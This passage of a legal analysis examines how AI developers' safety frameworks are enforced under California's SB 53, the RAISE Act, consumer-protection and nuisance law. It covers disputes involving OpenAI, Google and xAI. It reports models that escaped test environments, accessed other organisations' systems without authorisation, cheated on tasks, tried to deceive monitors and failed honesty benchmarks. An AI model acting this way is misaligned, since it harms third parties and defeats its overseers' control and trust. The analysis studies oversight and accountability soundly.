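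The disputed safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, rather than to stop customers from misusing it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's claim that the High rating required these misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

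Several outside critics disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that two other AI safety commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. Their views are not court rulings, but OpenAI has not pointed to any outsider who read the clause its way before the dispute.

There are three ways to read the clause, and each has a different legal result:

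- If the clause clearly required misalignment safeguards for any High cyber rating, OpenAI breached its compliance duty by going ahead without them.
- If the clause clearly required them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, OpenAI complied, provided its judgement about autonomy was sound. This is hard to square with its own word "ambiguous".
- If the clause was ambiguous, the stricter reading was at least a reasonable one. By ruling it out, OpenAI arguably made a material modification, and it then had until 7 March to publish a modified framework with a justification. A passage in a model's safety report is neither.

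OpenAI's best answer to the compliance claim therefore weakens its position on publication. It could argue that explaining a text does not modify it, and that the 30-day publication rule applies only when the words change. This argument is serious because "modification" ordinarily suggests an edit. But if it is right, a company can narrow any unclear commitment without following the rule.

A company can also reinterpret a clause without a board vote, notice or justification, and the interpretation applies from the day the company wrote the clause, whereas a revision governs only later conduct. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes the disputed protections as safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI's staff were using the model widely before 5 February, the alleged breach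 began before the company published its clarification, and a real amendment on that date would have come too late to cover that use.

A court would have to decide what the clause meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would help the state. They are also reluctant to penalise anyone under an unclear rule. That would help OpenAI, but less than usual, because OpenAI wrote the clause and could hardly claim it lacked fair warning. OpenAI's past practice would not clarify the meaning, because this was the first model to receive a High cyber rating. Drafts of the April 2025 revision and messages from the weeks before release would be the best evidence.

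Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said proxy evaluations had shown no such autonomy and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

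OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two capabilities. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, its safety report for the model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High cyber threshold but was treating it as High anyway. It also lacked definitive evidence on autonomy, but there it concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. The framework may allow both approaches, but a state lawyer would ask why OpenAI was cautious only where caution did not trigger the disputed safeguards.

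The statement rule raises a smaller issue. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher reports that on page 29 the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A reader who stopped at the introduction could have been misled, but OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the same document on the day of release, which is good evidence of good faith. The exception also requires the interpretation to be reasonable, and that depends on the same wording as the compliance claim.

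All of this assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's frontier AI framework in February. OpenAI did not publish the document it now designates as its framework until 28 May, and Marchetti describes that document as the company's first to map its safety practices explicitly onto SB 53. OpenAI would gain little by denying that the Preparedness Framework was binding, because unless it had designated another document earlier, it would then have had no published framework for almost five months. Its spokesperson did not make that argument, and told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

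A representative of California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nothing public since then shows that the office brought an SB 53 claim over the model.

### Similar disputes at Google and xAI

The dispute over Google began on 12 February, when the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard reasoning problems. According to Gallagher, the update scored 84.6 per cent on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

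Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing the updated Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, but Google does not appear to have confirmed this.

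If Google ran new evaluations before the launch, it probably kept the promise as Gallagher quotes it, because the promise is to evaluate. Publication is a separate issue, because on Gallagher's inference users had a new model for seven days without a transparency report. Google's first answer could then also be a problem under the statement rule, since Google told a watchdog that old tests covered a model they had never examined. Google could reply that its second answer corrected the first. The publication and statement claims both depend on what Deep Think was running on, which is known only inside Google.

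The xAI dispute involves a much more precise commitment. In August 2025 the company tightened its framework by replacing a placeholder draft with a version that barred deployment of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher reports that xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. She argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent.

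SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty. If a large developer released a coding model in 2026 that scored 71.9 against a limit of 50, and its statutory framework had no exception for coding models, the state would have a strong case because the score would clearly exceed the limit. Adding an exception after the release would not help. The developer's better defence might be that a small coding model had used fewer than 10^26 computing operations and so was not a frontier model.

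A company has less room to argue about whether it broke a numerical limit, even a lenient one, than a strict but vague safeguard like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise against publishing a number.

### OpenAI's new framework and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, so any later dispute would depend on that document instead. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its "own approach", including practices that go beyond legal requirements. On a web page about the new document, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

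If the Preparedness Framework had been binding until then, this change replaced the whole statutory text and was plainly a material modification. It also loosened what the law could enforce. In the new framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds mitigations, but it does not list the safeguards that each level of danger requires. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts. The new framework also omits the clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI would still be answerable for the February release under the old text, but it could release a similar model in June without raising the same dispute.

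OpenAI would have owed a justification by 27 June. On its web page, it says the new document applies relevant parts of the older approach to specific regulatory obligations. That explains why it wrote a new document, but not why the binding one omits certain safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it has abandoned nothing because it still follows the Preparedness Framework. As far as outsiders can tell, that is true of its practice, but SB 53 penalises departures from the binding document, and OpenAI had just moved those safeguards out of it.

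The new framework led to the second allegation within four months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, with a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, with different mitigations for each tier. OpenAI did not assign these tiers in any of the three system cards.

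The four risk categories in OpenAI's text are cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation has no tiers, because OpenAI regards its approach there as "exploratory". The text does not tie mitigations to particular tiers. In the main sentence, OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which leaves it room not to use them. It also does not expressly promise to publish the tier it assigns.

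Three other sentences help the Midas Project more. OpenAI writes, without qualification, that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk. It also writes that it documents a justification for accepting the risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting at launch. If OpenAI reviewed the tiers for Astra, its transparency report should have summarised the result. If it did not, it broke its promise to review them. Only internal records would show whether it did the review.

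The allegation is weak for cyber offence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework. This means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Frontier Governance Framework's description of Tier 3 is almost the same. A reader who knew the Critical rating could work out the tier, so the missing label is hard to call a material failure. But OpenAI can't easily claim that a cyber tier was impracticable when it had just published the equivalent rating.

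Loss of control is a stronger ground. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this risk, so no equivalent rating exists. The risk was already a practical concern, since OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic settings. It also reported a trend, which OpenAI was still investigating, in how well developers can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. These findings bear directly on the tiers for loss of control, which describe a model's ability to evade monitoring, but a reader can't tell from them whether Astra is in Tier 1, 2 or 3. The difference is large, because a Tier 3 model can hide so well that its overseers can't reliably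 detect it.

OpenAI could fairly say that it had described these tiers as exploratory, except for self-improvement, and that detailed evidence is worth more than a number. It did not make that argument in its statement to Forlini. It said it was confident in its compliance, that it shared findings through its system cards, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

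That last point may hurt OpenAI in court because it supports the argument that both documents bind the company. OpenAI writes in the statutory framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves deployments. If a court accepted that argument, the misalignment safeguards from the February dispute would be binding again.

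Each of the three releases could count as a violation, for a maximum total penalty of $3 million. No official finding on the allegation appears to be public. California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other law.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face attack

The July attack raised the February question again, with Fortune reporting that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. By July those safeguards were in the voluntary document, so the compliance duty covered them only if the state could show that the statutory framework relied on that document. The statutory framework applies to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from models getting round human oversight. It does include the sentence "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default",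 meaning that OpenAI runs models in isolated environments with limited access to outside networks. An escape from such an environment doesn't show that OpenAI failed to build one, so the state would need evidence that the restrictions were missing or switched off.

On 18 August OpenAI announced changes to its practices. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that OpenAI linked the stronger safeguards to its models' growing cyber capabilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI was also extending its monitoring, building in security safeguards earlier and applying tougher ones when it scaled up later stages of training,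 and it had paused some training for two weeks. It presented these changes as part of a wider tightening, not only as a response to the attack.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) described layers of protection from research to public release, including sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

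A company does not breach its framework by doing more than it requires, so OpenAI's tougher safeguards raise no issue. OpenAI also has no duty to keep them. It announced them in a news post and did not write them into its statutory framework, so it can drop them without publishing a justification, provided that it no longer claims to use them. Under the acts, a company therefore takes on less legal risk by tightening its practices outside its framework than inside it.

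One commitment in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework may narrow this freedom. OpenAI commits to keeping the framework up to date with its "policies and procedures" under SB 53. If the new safeguards are now part of its procedures, the state could argue that OpenAI has to add them to the framework. The commitment sets no deadline, and the next full assessment is due within 12 months of the last.

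OpenAI will be revising its thresholds soon after a model crossed the highest one, when the motive to move a threshold is strongest. A higher bar for "Critical" might reflect better knowledge of what the models can do, or it might exempt Astra's successors from the safeguards that Astra needed. The test is whether a model with Astra's abilities would still trigger the same safeguards under the revised framework.

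### Whether frameworks have weakened overall

Individual cases can't show whether frameworks as a whole are getting weaker. In the most detailed study, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores do not simply reflect demands that nobody can meet.

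The study examined cases in which a revision had made commitments less specific or less strong, and how this affected the scores. Because it looked for weakenings, its finding that some commitments had weakened can't show whether companies strengthened others by as much.

The study acknowledges other limits. It scored companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, it checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, and some scores depended on judgement. The scores also predate the 2026 changes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed a pledge to pause, which the study treats as something a good framework should contain, but added public goals and outside review, which might raise its governance score. Nobody appears to have scored the old and new versions on the same scale.

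They found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which helps explain why weakening is hard to measure. Companies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A reader can see that a limit has moved from 50 to 60 per cent, but if "acceptable" comes to cover more risk than it used to, the text stays the same. OpenAI's statutory framework also uses "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

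Other comparisons describe frameworks but don't track how they change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets out what twelve policies have in common in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but doesn't score them. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, an online guide, compares the 2025 versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that they have a similar basic structure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but that count doesn't show whether the updates made the frameworks stronger or weaker.

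The Midas Project tracks changes on a public dashboard called Watchtower, and Gallagher reports that commitments consistently give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The dashboard is useful because it records specific texts and dates. But the campaigning group behind it looks for violations, so a company that quietly keeps an inconvenient promise is unlikely to appear on it. The dashboard can show that weakening happens at the leading companies, but not how often they keep their commitments.

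The number of companies with a framework has grown from one in September 2023 to twelve. The evidence shows that the leading frameworks have weakened particular commitments, including the most demanding one, and added duties to report and explain, but it does not establish a net decline. To determine whether the frameworks have weakened overall, researchers would have to score every dated version of each one against the same criteria, including the versions that strengthened commitments. For SB 53, they would also have to separate the statutory documents from the voluntary ones, since a company can now strengthen one while weakening the other.

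## Liability under general consumer protection and nuisance law

The state has no claim under SB 53 or the RAISE Act against a developer that weakens its framework openly, honestly and on time. The developer must still obey the general laws on business conduct and public harm. California's Attorney General relied on those laws when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A developer sued under those laws for weakening its framework could argue that the legislature has dealt with safety frameworks specifically and has let companies revise them, so nobody should be able to challenge a revision under an older, vaguer law.

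### What the Unfair Competition Law prohibits

California's UCL bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice that meets any one of these three prongs violates the statute.

Under the UCL's unlawful prong, a business that breaks almost any other law in the course of trade also breaks the UCL. If a developer publishes a weakened framework in compliance with SB 53, there is no violation to support a claim under this prong. But a developer that released a model without a promised test, and deleted the promise only afterwards, has breached SB 53 and so probably the UCL. The UCL claim is useful to the state because SB 53 provides only a penalty, whereas under the UCL a court can order the company to stop.

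This prong may also let more officials sue over a breach of SB 53. Only the Attorney General can recover the SB 53 penalty, but district attorneys and the lawyers of some cities and counties can sue under the UCL. One of them could plead the breach as an unlawful practice and ask for the UCL's own penalty. The developer would answer that the legislature wanted a single enforcer. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), when it let a plaintiff sue under the UCL over cigarette sales to minors even though the plaintiff could not enforce the ban on those sales directly. SB 53 overrides recent local laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a city attorney suing under the UCL would be enforcing state law.

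A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. A public prosecutor does not have to show that anyone believed the statement or lost money. SB 53's statement rule is similar but has a good-faith exception that the UCL lacks. Under the UCL, an honest mistake can lead a court to reduce the penalty, but it does not excuse the breach. SB 53's exception covers only the subdivision that contains it, so a developer whose reassuring justification was sincere and reasonable could avoid liability under the statement rule but still be liable under the UCL if the justification was likely to mislead.

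The developer might reply that a safety framework is a contribution to public debate, which the constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made that argument about press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court rejected it, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. Most framework commitments are also factual claims about the developer's own operations, and their audience includes customers.

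The unfair prong is the vaguest, and the only one that could apply to a weakening that is both lawful and honest. The California Supreme Court has not settled how to judge unfairness in cases about consumers, and lower courts use three tests:

- **Balancing.** The court weighs the harm from a practice against the company's reasons for it. A developer that dropped outside tests to save two weeks, when its own safety team thought the danger serious, would do badly.
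- **Public policy.** The practice must offend a policy that the legislature has declared in a particular law. SB 53 is the obvious source, but its main policy is transparency, which an open weakening respects. The state could cite the legislature's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care, although a finding imposes no duty.
- **Consumer injury.** Some courts borrow the federal test, which asks whether a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could hardly have avoided it, but until one happens the state can point only to a risk.

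Under all three tests, the state's case is weakest when the developer posts the revised framework and strongest once the missing safeguard has contributed to harm.

Courts can also order a company to return money it took from people through a breach. Public prosecutors can seek a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, which under the UCL is added to penalties under other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. It would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's $1 million limit for a single violation. But courts have some discretion in counting violations, and for deceptive statements they often count each communication or each recipient. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation, under the UCL and a companion law on false advertising. A developer that emailed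 a misleading account of its new framework to 10,000 customers could face up to $25 million if a court counted each email, but at most $2,500 for releasing one untested model if a court counted the release once.

### Whether the law clearly permits a weakening

The developer's main defence comes from *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). Los Angeles Cellular was one of two companies licensed to provide mobile phone service in the city, and it sold handsets below cost to attract subscribers. It was sued by rivals that sold handsets but could not offer the service. A separate statute banned below-cost sales only when the seller intended to harm competitors, and the trial judge had found that Los Angeles Cellular had no such intent.

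The California Supreme Court held that if the legislature has permitted conduct, or has considered a situation and decided that nobody should be able to sue, courts cannot use the UCL to override that decision. This "safe harbor" applies only if another law actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. A law that merely fails to ban the conduct is not enough. For example, the court noted, the robbery statute does not prohibit murder, but it does not make murder lawful either. The court found no safe harbor for the defendant, Los Angeles Cellular, and sent the UCL claim back for a new trial.

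A developer has a reasonable argument that SB 53 meets this condition. The act requires developers to review their frameworks every year and update them "as appropriate", so the legislature expected frameworks to change. The act also specifies what a developer must do after a material change, which suggests that nothing more is necessary. Legislators considered stricter controls, including outside audits, and removed them. A court that called a weaker framework unfair would impose the minimum standard that the legislature rejected.

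The text supports the state more strongly. SB 53 contains several permissions, and they are worded differently from the publication rule. A developer "may make redactions" on listed grounds. If it includes its transparency report in a longer document, such as a system card, it "shall be deemed in compliance". The same words protect a developer that follows a designated federal standard for reporting incidents. The publication rule has no such language and only requires a developer that makes a material modification to publish and justify it. A duty to report an event is poor evidence that the event is lawful, just as a duty to report a car accident does not make the driving that caused it lawful.

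The argument also doesn't separate editing a framework from acting under the edited version. Even if the legislature clearly permitted the edit, the danger usually comes from releasing a model without tests or running it internally without monitoring, and neither statute permits that. The developer may have a safe harbour for rewriting its framework, but not for what it does under the new version.

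Under section 5(c) of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the act's duties are "cumulative" with duties under other law, do not relieve anyone of those duties, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". This clause is outside the Business and Professions Code sections that contain the framework rules, but it has the same legal force as the codified sections. New York's almost identical clause is in the body of its statute, as section 1424 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

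These clauses come close to defeating the safe-harbour argument, because it is hard to find clear permission in an act that expressly relieves nobody of other duties. A developer could still argue that the legislature did not want UCL penalties on top of SB 53's own, because SB 53's whistleblower section preserves "remedies or penalties" under other state laws, while section 5(c) mentions only "rights or remedies". The UCL's rule that its penalties are cumulative is a good answer. At most, the argument would spare the developer a second fine for the same breach, and a court could still order the company to change its conduct.

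The clauses preserve other law without making it stricter. The state still has to prove that the conduct was unfair under one of the three tests, and a judge may give the developer credit for doing openly what the legislature expected companies to do.

### Public nuisance

In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Public officers can ask a court to order the responsible party to end the nuisance, a remedy called abatement.

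Section 3482 of California's Civil Code creates a safe harbour from nuisance claims for anything done "under the express authority of a statute", but courts read it narrowly. In *Greater Westchester Homeowners v. City of Los Angeles* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that the laws authorising the city to run its airport did not protect it from claims about aircraft noise, because they did not expressly approve the noise. A law that lets a developer revise its safety framework is a much weaker basis for the defence than one that authorises a city to run an airport.

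Publishing a weakened framework does not in itself interfere with anybody, so the state would have to base a nuisance claim on what the developer did next. Courts are also reluctant to act against harm that is only possible. But the developer's justification for the change could become evidence. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. If a developer announces that it is dropping outside tests and accepting a higher risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, its candour protects it under the statement rule. In a nuisance case after an attack, however, the same announcement would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

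### What the privacy-policy cases add

No enforcer appears to have penalised a company under general law just for openly loosening a safety framework. The closest precedents concern privacy policies, which are public promises that companies write themselves and can edit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has brought cases against several companies that changed theirs. SB 53 could not shield a developer from the FTC, because a state cannot permit what a federal statute forbids.

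Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, promised in its privacy policy that it would not sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. A few months later it rewrote the policy to allow this, and carried on renting information it had collected under the old one. The FTC made three allegations:

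1. Gateway deceived customers by renting their information while it was still promising not to.
2. Gateway acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one.
3. Gateway deceived customers by failing to notify them of the change as the old policy had promised.

Gateway settled in 2004 without admitting a breach. It agreed not to apply such changes to existing information unless customers actively consented, and paid $4,608, the amount it had earned from the rentals.

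The first and third allegations apply easily to safety frameworks. The first corresponds to a developer breaking a commitment and then deleting it, and the third to a developer ignoring its own amendment procedure. SB 53 already penalises both kinds of conduct. The second allegation matters more when a developer publishes a weakened framework, because the FTC treated the change of policy itself as wrongful, however clearly the company had written the new text.

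The FTC has used the same theory since. In its 2011 case against Facebook, it alleged that the company had changed its settings so that information users had chosen to keep private became public. In 2023 it acted against 1Health.io, a genetic-testing company that widened the range of businesses with which it could share customers' data, including data it already held. In February 2024 FTC staff published guidance warning AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to permit new uses of existing data could be unfair or deceptive. Both cases settled, and the guidance does not bind courts, but the FTC won an older case against the pest-control company Orkin, which had promised customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they renewed, then raised the fee on more than 200,000 contracts. The FTC ruled this unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1988.

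In all of these cases, people gave the company money or data in reliance on its promise, and the company kept what they gave while withdrawing the promise. The public gives a developer nothing in return for a safety framework, and the people most at risk from a weakened framework may never have heard of the developer, so there is no earlier bargain for it to break. The FTC's remedy would also be hard to apply, because Gateway could write to its customers and ask for consent, but a developer cannot ask everyone whom a biological weapon might kill.

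The distinction between old and new data also helps the developer. Gateway remained free to apply its new policy to information it collected later. A developer that drops a test for future models is similarly changing how it will act from now on.

The precedents fit better when a developer weakens protection for a model that customers already use. Suppose a bank signs a three-year contract for a model and builds its fraud checks around it, partly because the developer's framework promises continuous monitoring for dangerous behaviour. A year later, the developer stops this monitoring, including for the bank's model. The bank has already paid and would find it expensive to switch, so its position is close to that of Orkin's customers. An enforcer could argue that the developer must either keep monitoring the model until the contract ends or get the bank's consent. The developer would answer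 that the bank knew the framework was open to revision. This defence is stronger than Orkin's, because Orkin's contracts fixed the fee. The outcome would probably depend on the contract terms, and the bank's losses would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

The FTC usually cannot obtain a penalty for a first breach of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But its settlements produce binding orders, and breaking an order is expensive. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the order that ended the 2011 case. If a developer accepted an order to carry out its published safety tests, it could not drop the tests by editing its website, because only the FTC or a court could change the order.

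### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta had claimed the power to use older laws against AI companies well before the Hugging Face attack. In September 2025, weeks before SB 53 became law, he and Delaware's Attorney General wrote to OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety. "All consumer protection laws apply," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). He added that his office cared about the outcome and left the method to the company.

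California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena around the end of that month, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office complained that OpenAI had responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted correspondence, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites the news site CyberScoop.

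The 31-page complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, it contains two claims. The first is that OpenAI breached the UCL by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents access other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is that its unsafe training and testing are a public nuisance because the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing that way.

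The clearest example of an allegedly deceptive statement is OpenAI's assurance that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta contrasts the company's promises with models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them.

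The state also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. IBTimes UK reports that the company told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Among other incidents, the complaint alleges that models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

Neither the complaint's caption nor its opening paragraphs mention SB 53, and neither of its two claims seeks SB 53's penalties. Press accounts do not report that the state alleges a breach of OpenAI's statutory framework. The closest allegation, about strict control and constant oversight, concerns what OpenAI told the public about its testing, and the state does not need the framework to prove it. The state could still cite SB 53 under the unlawful prong without listing it in the caption, and it could ask to amend its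 complaint later.

The state has not publicly explained this choice, but SB 53 did not fit the case well. The attack happened before any release that required a transparency report, it was apparently not a reportable incident, and OpenAI's statutory framework was loosely worded. Most importantly, SB 53 does not provide for court orders, and a court order seems to be what Bonta mainly wants. The Associated Press reports that he is asking a judge to make the company change its business practices. The state also wants OpenAI to return money and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. California courts used to refuse to order defendants to give up profits under the UCL unless the profits had come from the victims, but legislation passed in 2023 lets the Attorney General seek such orders.

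The penalties may be small compared with those under SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every person who received a misleading statement.

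CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its continuing cooperation with the Attorney General's office. He did not argue in these statements that compliance with SB 53 protected the company, although OpenAI could still do so in court. No ruling on the claims or formal answer from OpenAI appears to have been public by early December 2026.

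The suit did not arise from a published weakening, but its claims can be applied to a hypothetical one. Suppose that in June OpenAI had deleted the sentence on isolated environments from its statutory framework, published the new version on time, and explained that isolation was slowing its research. After the attack, the state could not have used the deleted sentence to show a breach of the compliance duty. The deception claim would also have been weaker, because OpenAI would have told the public that it no longer guaranteed isolation, although the state could still have challenged its other assurances about strict control. The nuisance claim would have been as strong, and perhaps stronger, because OpenAI would have deliberately removed a safeguard whose absence mattered in the attack a month later.

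The nuisance claim is also the less certain of the two. Judges have disagreed about how far nuisance law should extend beyond land and pollution to modern industrial products, and OpenAI can argue that a single intrusion into one company's servers did not affect a considerable number of people. The state would point to the other incidents and the risk of worse ones.

### Enforcers in other states

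Even if a California court accepted the safe-harbour argument, it would not help a developer elsewhere, because SB 53 cannot permit conduct under another state's law. Several other states have already sued OpenAI under their general laws. On 1 June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reports. Most of the allegations concern harm to children and other users rather than safety frameworks.

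Alabama's investigation is more relevant. In August its Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the safety controls and oversight related to the Hugging Face attack violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex (2026). Alabama has no equivalent of SB 53, so the inquiry concerns the quality of the controls rather than whether OpenAI followed or properly revised a published document. A coalition that includes the Iowa Attorney General's Office has similarly asserted that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe poses an imminent risk of substantial harm.

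New York's Attorney General will be able to enforce the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027, alongside her existing powers. In June, her office subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 attorneys general, asking about its company policies, among other things (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). She can sue over repeated fraud or illegality under the state's Executive Law, and over deceptive practices under section 349 of the General Business Law. Section 349's complete defence covers only compliance with federal rules, so a developer that revised its framework exactly as the RAISE Act requires could not rely on it.

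## Proposals and rules that would limit weakening

A developer that openly weakens its framework faces little risk of liability under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and general law is most useful to the state after a company has deceived or harmed someone. Legislators and advocates have proposed several ways to limit weakening more directly. Each would restrict developers' right to revise their frameworks, so the value of these proposals depends on how much good that right does.

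### Arguments for and against free revision

The main argument for letting companies revise their frameworks freely is that nobody yet knows which safety measures work. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early risk entrenching ineffective rules and those who wait may leave society exposed. They think SB 53 eases the dilemma because companies can design their own practices but must disclose the evidence behind them, so later laws can rest on better information. On this view even a published weakening is useful, since officials can learn from the justification which commitments a company found pointless or too burdensome. The study discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

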